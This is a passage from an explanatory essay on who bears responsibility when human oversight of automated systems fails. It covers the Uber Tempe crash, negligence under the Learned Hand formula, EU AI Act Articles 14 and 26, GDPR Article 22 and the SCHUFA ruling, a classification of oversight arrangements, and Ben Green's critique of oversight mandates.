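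So the idea fits the legal outcome better than the crash, because the operator deserved part of the blame but received all of the criminal punishment. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, go further, saying that she also bore civil liability while Uber escaped all legal liability. That is hard to reconcile with Uber's settlement, although a settlement isn't a finding of fault.

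Anthropic's incidents don't fit Elish's pattern. No operator was there to take the blame, and the company didn't blame an employee or its contractor. However, this is the company's own account, no court has tested it, and nobody died. Companies may be less willing to accept responsibility when a prosecutor is involved.

### Who could have taken precautions

Blaming the company needn't mean excusing the operator. American courts often judge negligence with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, under which someone is negligent if

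B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. For the operator, the burden was to leave a television show for later. For Uber, it included paying a second operator and solving the radar conflict, both of which it did after the crash. Each of them can fail the test independently.

The formula can also excuse a reviewer. If the shop's agent has a 1% chance each year of wrongly deleting accounts, and that would cost customers $200,000, the expected loss is $2,000 a year. Keeping deleted accounts recoverable for 30 days would prevent that loss for $500 a year, so the shop would be negligent not to do it. The clerk could prevent it only by spending ten more minutes on each of 1,000 deletions, which would cost $5,000 at $30 an hour, so she wouldn't be negligent for not doing so.

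Htin objects that courts seldom have such figures for AI. The chance of a failure is often unknown, and a doctor may be unable to verify a pattern that only the software can detect. Courts may then reason backwards from the accident and conclude that somebody must have been careless. Htin would give them firmer duties to apply:

- A company that uses AI would have to design the reviewer's job around what people can do, and train reviewers on how the system fails.
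- A developer whose system causes unexplained harm would be presumed negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk.
- Both would have to keep monitoring the system and report serious failures.

The second duty would help people like Herzberg's relatives, who can't inspect the software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive contains a related presumption for cases where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove what caused the harm. But a developer could have all the right paperwork and still sell a system that nobody can oversee in practice.

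### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act sets duties before any harm occurs. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, a provider has to make it possible for the overseers to:

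- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system then has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act puts these duties on companies and public bodies, not on the individual overseer, which makes it harder for them to blame her for failures she had little control over. But it doesn't decide who is liable if she misses something.

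The rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database, is stricter. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The checks must be separate because a second person who sees the first one's verdict may repeat it. If the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law, the Act allows an exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the areas where a false match could do the most damage.

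Uber's arrangement shows that a company could satisfy much of Article 14's list without achieving effective oversight. (The Act leaves most rules for vehicles to other laws, so this is only a comparison.) The operator had at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations, and she could disengage the system by touching the brake. The clearest gap concerned automation bias, since the NTSB found that Uber hadn't adequately recognised the risk of complacency. But the trials with physicians trained in AI suggest that being aware of a bias doesn't remove it.

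Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and whether "effectively" will come to require the kind of testing described in the previous section is undecided. The answer has also been postponed. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards for showing compliance weren't ready. Meanwhile, companies can consult the European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 paper on human oversight.

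### When a person's involvement counts

Whether a person took a real part in a decision already matters under EU data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based *solely* on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. Exceptions include cases where the affected person has explicitly consented.

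Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay, and banks decided whether to lend, so SCHUFA could argue that it had made no decision about anyone. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. A bank employee's involvement therefore doesn't necessarily relieve the company that produced the score of its duties.

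How often reviewers disagree with the computer is a poor test for token involvement, because even a perfect reviewer would seldom disagree with a computer that is seldom wrong. It makes more sense to ask what a reviewer looked at besides the computer's output and whether she could have changed the outcome.

Even human involvement that passes this test may not prevent harm. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals often departed from the AI's advice without correcting its unfairness.

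### How much control an arrangement allows

Chiodo and colleagues argue that laws focus too much on the person at the end of the process. They classify oversight arrangements using an idea from the theory of computation, the *oracle machine*, which is a program that can pause, query an outside source and continue with the answer. In their analysis, the source is a person. A question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and an order to stop doesn't count as an output.

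| Arrangement | Real questions | What the shop's clerk could do |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Let a refund proceed or stop it |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the output | Choose between a refund, an exchange and store credit |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | Work through the case with the agent, adding facts as they come up |

In trivial monitoring, the program computes the same result whoever is watching. In an endpoint action, the program does its work and leaves the last step to a person, an arrangement mathematicians call a *many-one reduction*. Involved interaction corresponds to a *Turing reduction*, in which the program can query the person repeatedly and use her answers. With the same person answering, involved interaction can solve the widest range of problems and gives her the most chances to notice that something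 is wrong. Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require at least an endpoint action in high-stakes cases, and ideally involved interaction.

The loan officers in the SCHUFA case formally had an endpoint action, but Chiodo and colleagues reclassify it as trivial monitoring because the officers looked only at the score, which a computer could have done.

Giving someone a real decision also does little good if they lack the means to make it well. When fire broke out at Notre-Dame cathedral in 2019, the alarm system (which didn't use AI) relied on people to check for a fire and call the fire brigade. Its message didn't give the exact location. The employee on duty was on his third day on the job, and the guard he sent went to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

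The classification measures how much a person influences the computation, not how much she influences the harm. Chiodo and colleagues class the Tempe operator as a trivial monitor because she could take over from the software but not change how it made decisions. Yet braking in time would probably have saved Herzberg's life. Similarly, a clerk who can only stop a refund has a lot of power over the customer waiting for it. Where the main danger is one bad action, a reliable way to stop it may be more useful than a long conversation with the agent.

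More interaction also makes responsibility harder to assign. If a clerk answers 20 yes-or-no questions during a case, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of answers. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that greater human influence unavoidably makes it harder to explain who caused a failure. "Unavoidably" seems too strong, because a log shows which sequence occurred even though nobody could have predicted it. But the log can't show whether a different answer to the seventh question would have prevented the mistake. Someone would have to rerun the case to find out, and the agent might behave differently the second time.

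Where causes are this tangled, Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts might borrow from British cases about asbestos. Workers who developed a fatal cancer often couldn't prove which employer's asbestos had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords held that each employer who had materially increased the risk was liable for a share of the damages, so one responsible for 30% of a worker's exposure would pay 30%. (Parliament soon changed the rule for this cancer so that a victim could claim the full amount from any of them.)

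This would avoid putting the whole burden on the operator. But a court has no unit for comparing an inattentive operator with a missing second operator and a disabled brake, whereas it can count years of exposure to asbestos. Experts could estimate how much each raised the chance of a crash, as Volvo's simulations did for the brake, but the shares would be open to argument.

### Whether the law should require oversight at all

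Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, makes a more basic objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed or controversial algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and if something goes wrong, that official shields the agency and the vendor from blame.

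Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the justification.

Experiments on reviewers support the first half of Green's argument, at least as a warning against assuming that oversight works. The claim that oversight rules make bad systems more acceptable is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems governments would have rejected without those rules. An agency may lack evidence about its existing officials too, and a strict version of Green's proposal could keep a bad manual process in place when an automated one would be better. To avoid that, the agency would have to test both processes on the same cases.

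The main reply to Green is that catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. A person with authority over a decision also gives those affected someone to appeal to. Even where the GDPR permits a fully automated decision based on a contract or consent, people can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

Reviewing appeals is also easier than routine approval. The shop's original clerk refused 199 refunds a month, 49 of them wrongly. If 40 of those 49 customers appealed, along with 20 of the 150 who weren't owed anything, two-thirds of the appeals would be justified. The reviewer would see errors far more often than a clerk who checks every refund, and customers could provide information the agent never had. The reviewer should be someone other than the clerk, with the power to reverse the clerk's decisions.

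The reply is therefore a better argument for a right of appeal than for having someone approve every decision. Appeals can't replace the evidence Green asks for, because people may not know that an algorithm has treated them unfairly. When the harm is irreversible, as it was in Tempe, an appeal comes too late, so the company has to show that its oversight works before it puts the system on the road.
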